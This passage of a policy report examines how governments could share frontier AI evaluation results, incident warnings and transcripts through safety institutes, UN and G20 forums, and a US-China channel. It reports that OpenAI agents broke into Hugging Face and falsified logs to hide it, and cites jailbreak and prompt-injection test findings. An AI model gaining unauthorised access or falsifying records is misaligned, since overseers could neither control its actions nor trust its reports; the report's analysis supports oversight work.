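Members would have to change how they work if they wanted a secure channel. Australia's team for the third exercise included researchers from a university institute and from outside organisations such as Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This is a sensible way for a new institute to find expertise when the tests are public, but a developer that had lent Britain an unreleased model would want to know which of these people could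 read the transcripts. Britain also has to consider how the Americans would react, since it nearly lost early access to American models in September 2026, though it is not known to have passed any secrets to the Network.

Britain's response to the interest in its Mythos Preview tests shows the Network's uses and limits. Kendall promised best practice in April, and Reuters reported that it was due at the institutes' July meeting. The members completed their guidance by then, but this was three months after the tests, and the guidance did not cover agents, the subject that had caught the other governments' attention. Any of those governments that wanted the transcripts would have had to ask Britain directly.

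### Methods first, or only methods?

One can defend this record by arguing that governments need common methods before they can usefully exchange results. The mathematics test is good evidence for this argument. If Singapore had sent its partners only a score of 89.9 percent, they would have underestimated the model because of a few lines of code. A similar mistake in testing for a dangerous capability could falsely reassure several governments at once.

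But the institutes found that mistake because they exchanged results, and they corrected it within weeks by also sharing code and transcripts. The American and British institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, more than a year before the Network agreed on its eight points. Common methods make a foreign result easier to interpret, but two governments can understand each other's results without them if each sends its full set-up with the score.

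A less generous explanation is that the members settled for what was easy to share. They used public tests and, as far as the reports show, no unreleased models. For most of the models, they withheld either the identity or the scores. Fifteen months after promising to share results "as appropriate", they still listed what to share as an open question. They have not adopted Canada's guidance on the subject as a common rule.

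The joint testing took some effort, since participants translated thousands of prompts and checked the answers by hand. Few institutes could have tested safeguards in both Kiswahili and Telugu alone. The tests found weak protection against jailbreaks in several languages, which is useful to know in any country where people use those models. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, had this kind of work in mind when she called the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) argues that the institutes should help the UN's scientific panel define what to measure and how. She is praising shared measurement, which doesn't require governments to trust each other with secrets.

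The argument that methods must come first fits the Network's record well until about mid-2025, but it has become less convincing since. The members don't appear to have published a fourth joint exercise, while the models have gone from solving public hacking puzzles to completing attacks on whole simulated networks. For now, a government would do well to use the Network to agree on test settings and discuss findings it is ready to publish, and to send transcripts from unreleased models some other way.

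Several members could test whether they are ready to share more by running the same attack simulation on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which would not require any developer's permission. They could exchange the full transcripts under agreed handling rules, then check whether their conclusions matched and the files stayed private. A leak would do some harm, but much less than the leak of a file on an unreleased model.

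## Sharing through the UN, the OECD and the G20

Most governments do not belong to the International Network and can discuss frontier AI only in larger forums, mainly the UN or, for the bigger economies, the G20. The OECD has a narrower membership but publishes much of what it collects. No government is known to have given any of these forums a confidential evaluation result. The forums work with published research, developers' accounts of their own practices, and briefings.

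| Forum | Who takes part | What it receives about AI testing | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Published research | Summarise the evidence |
| UN scientific panel | Experts working under a UN mandate | Scientific evidence | Publish assessments for all members |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies and civil society | The panel's assessment and participants' views | Discuss policy |
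| OECD reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Descriptions of how they manage risk | Publish and compare the answers |
| UN Security Council | Fifteen states | Briefings from experts and companies | Debate, and pass binding resolutions if no permanent member objects |
| G20 | Large economies, the EU and the African Union | Warnings from financial regulators | Agree political statements |

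### Two scientific assessments

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record disagreements. Ireland's member recorded an objection that the tone was too negative. But Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the British government had set the procedures alone and given Bengio the final say over the text.

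This made the report quick to produce but less representative of the world. An interim version appeared in May 2024, about six months after the summit. Only a few dozen countries took part, and most were rich.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a body with a broader mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel has a three-year remit and published a preliminary report in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that unnamed participants in a July 23 discussion thought the panel had taken the UN beyond its usual concern with capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) and into safety and security.

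The two reports cover many of the same risks, including biosecurity, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. The panel's critics include Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues, who argue in an article listed by Brookings that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has announced a way to take in classified or proprietary data. Both can therefore cite UK AISI's public post on Mythos Preview, but not the transcripts behind it. Any ministry can read that post the day it appears, but a synthesis adds a judgement about whether other tests agree and how much they prove. A ministry without its own experts may need that judgement more than another score.

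The main weakness is timing, because open models catch up so quickly that an annual report may describe a dangerous capability after anyone can download a model that has it. Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN write broad reports with its member states over several years, while a separate body assesses advanced AI every year. They considered the network of institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as hosts for the annual report. They thought the OECD had a strong record of similar work but was somewhat exclusive.

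A published synthesis can still influence governments that receive no confidential findings. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that Chinese AI law uses the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. If they are right, the report has reached lawmakers in a country outside the allied groups.

### What developers tell the OECD

In 2023, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the code's reporting framework. Developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

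The companies themselves provide this information, which describes their methods. A developer can say that it tests every model for hacking ability without revealing how any model scored. Foreign officials can compare the companies' answers but can't use them to check whether any answer is accurate.

An updated version of the framework draws on additional sources of data, according to Brookings. Any data that come from outside the companies could provide some check on them. The update accompanies an effort to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing taxonomy of AI incidents. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that without a common taxonomy, reports from different places would be impossible to compare. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions for this reason.

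The participants also complained that they could see little of how developers manage risks internally, beyond model cards and published safety frameworks. They suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. The OECD already publishes answers to its questionnaire for the public. To serve institutions and evaluators, it would need a confidential version of the questionnaire and rules about who could read the replies.

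### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as an annual meeting on the safe development of AI, gaps in developing countries' capacity, ways to make national rules compatible, and AI's effects on society and the economy. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and 170 countries took part alongside companies and civil society.

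Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI co-led the Dialogue's work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), they want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, developers to publish their safety protocols, and incidents to be clearly reported after release. They argue that citizens and policymakers need the best scientific advice they can get because most research happens in industry, out of public view.

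Their first request is for a formal channel to carry the scientific panel's evidence into the Dialogue before it meets again in May 2027. They do not ask for confidential test results. The panel presented its assessment in Geneva, but the scientists and diplomats still work separately. If even published evidence has no formal route into the talks, a route for confidential evidence is probably a long way off.

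They also ask for a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, so that poorer governments and their researchers can afford to attend. Brookings notes that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, which makes it a risky place to build anything permanent.

Many governments may also need other things more than they need evaluation results. In the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. That ranking is reasonable for a ministry with no staff who can interpret detailed results.

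### Four requests to the Security Council

As president of the Security Council for the month, France convened a meeting on AI and international security on September 23, 2026. Bengio spoke, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each speaker asked for.

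Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting them. A broad forum could do this, because a report can describe what happened and what to check without explaining how to repeat the attack. Someone would still have to edit the reports before sharing them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and fast, accurate incident reporting. He also called for secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. Operators need to be included because they install the fixes, but there are many of them. At the hypothetical 2 percent leak rate used earlier, a single channel with 100 recipients would have an 87 percent chance of at least one leak. Many small channels would work better, each sending the details of a flaw to the people who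 can repair it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify whether commitments were being kept. He also proposed common testing standards, a notification system for serious incidents, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The evaluation systems would do the most to help governments that cannot test models themselves, but would also require the most from developers, who would have to provide the models. Even UK AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 that month. Amodei may well have been sincere, but a company can't easily give foreign states access if its own government objects.

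Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. These are essentially the transcripts that evaluators guard most closely. His request makes sense for a victim, who needs the trace to find out which systems the attacker reached, but sharing it more widely would also give others the working attack commands. The victim could get the trace immediately and everyone else after the flaws were fixed, though this would preserve some of the inequality Delangue complained about between a few countries and the rest of the world.

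### Governments' replies

The governments at the meeting disagreed about whether the UN should build any of this. The French foreign minister, who chaired it, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported that Russia's representative wanted each country to decide its own controls and said any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus.

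Britain's foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that UK AISI shares its expertise, testing capabilities and research, and works "hand in glove" with the United States (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The next day, Politico published its story about the White House and British testing.

The United States rejected new international bodies. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structures" and that dialogue at the UN must not move toward them. He had made the same argument in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

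His objection leaves some room for sharing. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that, in the same speech to the Council, he said it and similar bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices to build domestic capacity. Test methods would fit that description. On more sensitive matters, the US prefers to work with its allies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the government was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats.

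In a speech reported by Xinhua in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form exclusive "small circles" in technology and force others to choose sides. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and he called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. Fu was talking mostly about who may buy and sell technology, but a closed group for sharing test results would be open to the same criticism. Neither Xinhua nor dpa-AFX reports that he offered to share the results of Chinese tests.

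### What states outside the small groups have asked for

More governments now want to be heard on AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's debate that September, said 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* collects several of their statements.

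Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not be reduced to users of technology designed elsewhere or "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on other people's technology and rules.

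Pakistan raised a related worry at the Council in November, when its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, called for every UN member to help develop technologies that matter to all of humanity, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). A Turkish-language report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, adds that he opposed using technological security as a reason to deny other countries access to technology and infrastructure.

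Each of these governments wants a part in decisions about AI, but none of them asks for evaluation results or transcripts in these statements. Some may not know what a small group holds, which makes it hard to ask.

Their argument applies most directly to thresholds. If a few countries decide how dangerous a model must be before anyone issues a warning, every other country has to accept their decision. The G7's "trusted partners" scheme seems to be an example, since its members did not consult the Global South about it, according to The Next Web (2026). Briceño's concern about exposed systems also supports sharing warnings.

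Outside states do not all agree. Colombia's ambassador told the Security Council that his country understood the American position and shared its practical approach (Semana, *Colombia fijó su posición frente a la IA y su desarrollo*). He also called loss of control a serious risk, so a government can worry about frontier AI and still doubt that a new global body would help.

### The G20 and its financial regulators

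Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, may have made the best argument for telling outsiders more. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators for the G20. At the end of August 2026 he told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bogantes Zamora and Finlay explain that so many financial institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers that an attack on one weakness can spread quickly. If banks in São Paulo and London use the same software and only the London bank hears about a flaw, the London bank could still suffer when the São Paulo bank fails.

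Bailey gave a general warning and is not known to have shared unpublished test results. A broad forum can still use such a warning, because finance ministers can order their own banks to prepare.

PYMNTS's *US Urges G-20 to Take Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) reported that in the G20's other work that week, the United States was pressing members on September 1 to limit new regulation. The next day the group's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement supporting pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). It was an achievement for the United States and China to accept the same text on new technology, even though it covered topics that were easy to agree on.

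Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to make AI central to it. The foreign secretary mentioned cyber security, financial stability and a single set of global principles and standards as topics. Britain, which runs its own AI tests, will therefore set the agenda for a forum that includes China, India and Brazil. Financial regulators look like the most practical group to start with, because central banks already handle confidential information about commercial banks and findings about hacking would clearly be useful to them.

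### Rival organisations

China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

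In November China's legislature ratified the agreement. The foreign ministry then spoke of 38 founding members and of work to get the organisation physically running, according to a self-published article, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry described China as taking the lead in ratifying, so some other signatories had probably not yet ratified it. WAICO does not seem to be operating.

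People disagree about how much support it has. Participants in the Brookings discussion called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. Washington Examiner's *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own* cites a Reuters count of 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the original 29 members, and notes that India was absent. Serbia also joined. The 10 African countries are about a third of the founding members and a fifth of the countries in Africa, so "few" seems a little unfair.

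Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, an Asia research institute, warned against treating WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms, because governance and standards are only one of its purposes. The aims that Xinhua reported do not include testing models or exchanging results. China has mostly promised the members capacity, and the Brookings participants thought it had delivered more of this by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

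The United States leads a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and AI. Ten partners, including Germany, the EU and Costa Rica, joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Pax Silica has no known role in evaluation either, but many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models after Washington had held back Anthropic's Fable 5.

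WAICO and Pax Silica could make it harder to share evaluation findings, even though neither handles them. If governments come to see the two initiatives as opposing camps, a warning about a Chinese model from an American partner will look like salesmanship, as will a warning about an American model from a Chinese partner. Joining one does not rule out joining the other, however, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

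Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Caixin Global (2026) adds that he called for mutually recognised governance standards, including standards for testing models. These would help governments on either side understand each other's scores.

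The UN can't do much about this alone. In July the Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models or reporting on systemic risk in finance. The two governments have since agreed to hold their own talks. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

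### What would need secure handling

The broad forums can already publish assessments, compare developers' practices and discuss common standards, and none of this requires secrecy. They could also issue general warnings, as Bailey did. Altman's channels for new vulnerabilities and Amodei's evaluation systems need secrecy, because a leak could help an attacker or expose a developer's secrets.

No forum described here has a publicly known system for protecting such material. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue have not announced any vetted readers or protected computers. The OECD's framework exists to publish what it receives. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it would be unclear who would keep the files when the presidency moved to another country. The Security Council can meet in private, but the United States, China and Russia all have permanent seats, so all three would learn any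 secret shared there.

This does not rule out the UN system altogether, since the IAEA, which reports to the UN, already protects the intelligence that governments give it. But the United States currently opposes creating a comparable body for AI.

Bengio's incident mechanism could start much sooner. It could use the definitions in the OECD's taxonomy, though China and India are not OECD members and may not want to adopt a system they did not help to write. The UN could first ask both countries to revise the taxonomy. The countries using it would then need to agree how quickly to report incidents and whether a near-miss in a laboratory counts as one.

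## Sharing between the United States and China

Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November an American minister said he expected them to exchange testing methods too. Neither government has publicly promised to share evaluation results.

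### How two rivals differ from two allies

When the United States sends China a sensitive finding, it worries that China itself will misuse it, whereas Britain, sending one to Canada, worries that it will leak to someone else. The earlier leak calculation gave each recipient a 2 percent chance of leaking, but a rival can use a file against the sender as soon as it arrives. Suppose sharing brings 10 units of benefit and misuse does 100 units of harm. Sending the file to an ally with a 2 percent chance of leaking it then has an expected gain of 8 units, while sending it to a rival certain to misuse it brings a loss of 90. A government should therefore send a rival only information it can accept the rival using.

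Rivals can also gain from each other's ignorance. If American testers discover that a new set of tools makes a model far better at breaking into networks, they have good reason to hope Chinese testers don't find out. But if a Chinese developer can't tell that its agent is likely to escape from a test, the agent might escape and attack an American hospital.

A result also reveals how far ahead its holder is. If the United States told China privately that an unreleased model could get through a well-defended network, China would learn that such a model was possible and probably coming soon. A government that reported weak results every month and then stopped would also give its rival a strong hint that its results had improved.

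Shared results are also less useful if the country reporting them might hide bad ones. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a new American model is dangerous, and the Americans report that it is safe. If the Americans would always admit to a dangerous result, the officials can stop worrying. If the Americans would hide such a result half the time, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. If they would always hide it, the report is worthless and the chance stays at 30 percent.

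A government can also mislead without lying. To make its model look harmless, it could test it with a low token limit and report the score accurately. Or it could test five models and report on only three. An ally might ask for the transcripts to check the results, but a rival would probably not get them.

American testers can download leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and check claims about them. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can't check claims about them the same way.

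### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement and did not become a regular series. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

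The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Around the same time, the United States proposed a system of alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

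Trump and Xi approved the plan when Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House's wording is in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
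|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is minor, but it suggests that outsiders should read both accounts before relying on either.

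"Exchange views" is also a modest promise, because officials can discuss risks without sharing test results. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, applied the objection he had made at the UN to these talks, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more positive, saying the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

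A week after the summit, the channel seems to have been little more than an idea. The United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

On November 10 Bessent went further than the September text, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest public statement that the two countries might share anything about testing, but it was only one side's expectation.

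Trump and Xi met again on November 19, the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed a more definite agreement, but the Chinese account doesn't support it.

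Before the summit, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* predicted modest results. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA later noted that no written statement included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

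### Whether the November session took place

The dialogue was due to meet in November, but there is no public confirmation that it did, and no resulting agreement is known. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 as the date, but no other outlet seems to have reported that date. On November 24, a column on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the session as due that month.

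The silence is weak evidence that the two sides postponed it. China's commerce ministry had announced the first AI dialogue within days, and it was just as quick to publicise a late-November meeting on farm trade, which Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reported. It probably would have mentioned a successful AI session too. But officials might have met quietly, especially if they discussed recent incidents. The Shenzhen summit can't settle whether they met, because talks between presidents are different from a working session between officials who know how to test a model.

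Even if the session went ahead, nothing public suggests that either side shared an evaluation result. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for incident warnings, and Bessent has said he expects an exchange of methods, but neither the agreement nor his statement covers a particular model's test results.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times. His examples of incidents were a stolen model, a break-in using AI and a market crash. These would require quite different experts, and a theft might be the incident a government was least willing to report to its main rival.

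Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested narrower definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts but give earlier warning, since under Chan's definition the two sides might not use the channel until the harm had occurred.

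Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government won't announce an attack it ordered but has a strong reason to explain quickly when one of its companies loses control of an agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it would be unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that it had not ordered the attack.

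A government has to find out what happened before it can warn anyone. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for telling the other side. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case dates the attack to July 11–13, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A hotline between the two capitals would not have helped during that week. The agents had also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, so a government could unknowingly pass on a false account.

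Who answers also matters. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are senior enough to reach their presidents, which Sisson thought essential if an incident affected nuclear command systems. But they also run the trade negotiations, and officials in the middle of a dispute over chips may be tempted to delay a warning or ask for something in return. A small technical office allowed to send routine alerts on its own would reduce that risk.

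### What rivals can safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that the risks of cooperating on AI safety research depend on the subject, so a government shouldn't accept or reject such cooperation as a whole. It considers whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Thurnherr, whose method for sorting results appeared earlier, is a co-author.

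They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Verification means checking that a country or company is doing what it claims with its AI. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for carrying out a task safely. Rivals can work on both without showing each other their best models.

The paper is about joint research, but the same three risks also help sort the parts of an evaluation. The placements below apply the paper's reasoning to an unreleased American model.

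| What the US could send | Advances dangerous capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Creates an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of reporting uncertainty or detecting cheating | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Headline result | A little, by showing what is possible | Yes, the size of the American lead | A little |
| Prompts and tools used in a cyber test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcript of a successful attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
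| Warning that an agent has escaped | Hardly | Some | Some, if it names a weak system |

By this reasoning, sharing Bessent's "best practices" could be quite safe or very dangerous, depending on the practice. Explaining how to calculate an error range would help both countries and give neither an advantage. But the prompts that bring out a model's full hacking ability also count as testing practice, and no sensible government would send them to a rival. The two countries would need to separate the safe practices from the dangerous ones before exchanging any.

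The safest material has a different drawback, which is that much of it is already public. Chinese evaluators can read the International Network's guidance online. A private exchange would add more if each side explained how it uses such methods, such as which test results would lead it to ask a company to delay a release. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a Caixin column, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare those duties without discussing any particular model.

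Incident warnings also do fairly well in the table. They have another advantage over test results, which the three risks don't cover: the recipient can often check them. If China warned that one of its AI agents had entered an American company's network on Tuesday, the company could look for the intrusion. The United States has no comparable way to check a Chinese claim about a model it can't run.

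### When one rival tests the other's models

The United States already evaluates Chinese models without China's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, and NIST announced the findings in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

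These findings are useful to anyone thinking of using DeepSeek, including Chinese companies, and to DeepSeek itself. CAISI didn't have to trust a Chinese report or ask for permission. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 worked the same way.

Publication also let the Americans choose how to present their lead. The K3 assessment compared the Chinese model's results with much stronger American ones. A country that is ahead may therefore be happy to reveal the gap, at least for models the public already knows about. Chinese testers could repeat the tests on K3, but they would have to trust the American models' results, because the American testers had disabled safeguards that an ordinary customer can't switch off.

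The DeepSeek evaluation had an obvious political purpose as well. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to warn that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the jailbreak figures wrong, but a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that CAISI would have publicized the results less if DeepSeek had won.

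CAISI could reduce that suspicion with little effort by sending a Chinese developer its findings on safeguards a few weeks before publishing them, as it does with American companies before a release. The developer could then correct mistakes and fix some of the weaknesses. This would be a small exchange of real results that wouldn't require either side to reveal an unreleased model.

But this kind of testing works only while Chinese companies keep releasing their best models openly, and it begins only after release. If a Chinese company found a dangerous new capability in a closed model, CAISI might not know about it.

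### Whether to start with this pair or with allies

One view is that any serious exchange must begin with the United States and China, because they build the frontier models. Britain, Canada and Australia could share every result they have and still not learn anything about an unreleased Chinese model or be able to stop a Chinese company from releasing it. The United States and China are also the countries most likely to mistake each other's runaway AI agent for an attack, and an agreement among allies cannot prevent that.

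The opposing view is that governments should begin among allies, because the United States and China can neither protect nor check what they exchange. The American and British institutes have already tested models together and published the results, and the Five Eyes countries have secure systems for handling secrets. The United States and China have no publicly known equivalent. Triolo told VOA that even an incident channel would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought September's limited agreement might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

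The case for sharing evaluation results with allies first is much stronger than the case for starting with China. A transcript sent to China would immediately help a competitor, and a reassuring score from China would be hard to believe without a transcript. There is an equally strong case for starting incident warnings between the United States and China, because a warning is most valuable when the recipient might otherwise retaliate. The two governments don't need much trust to tell each other that an agent has escaped and that they are trying to stop it.

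The United States can work on sharing with its allies and with China at the same time, but it should consider how the two efforts look together. In the same week of September that it was working out an alert system with China, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers. The two decisions concerned different things, and China was not getting the models either. Even so, an ally might hesitate to share its findings with the United States if it didn't know which of them could come up in talks with China.

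Sharing evaluation results between the United States and China could become more realistic if the incident channel works. After a year or two of warnings, each side could check the other's reports against its own companies' logs to see whether they had been prompt and accurate. A good record would be better evidence of honesty than either government has now, but it would not prove that the other would be honest about a secret model, because lying is less risky when the other side cannot check.

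## Writing the rules that make a small group work

A few allies could share evaluation transcripts long before the United States and China trust each other's reports, but the allies would need to agree on who may read the transcripts, how soon to send them and what happens when a developer objects. No group of governments seems to have published a full set of such rules for AI evaluations, so whoever drafts the first set will have to adapt rules from elsewhere.

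Four older arrangements offer the most guidance on writing these rules. UKUSA, the British-American agreement on intercepted communications, grew into Five Eyes. The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Supervisory colleges bring together the regulators who oversee one international bank. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that cybersecurity teams put on the information they send each other.

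### Joining and leaving

The Australia Group has been choosing members for forty years. Its *Membership* criteria say that an applicant must make, export or tranship controlled goods, run effective export controls, punish violations and keep the members' exchanges confidential. Every existing member must also agree to admit the applicant. An AI group could similarly ask applicants for a working evaluator, a secure place to keep files and a law against leaking them.

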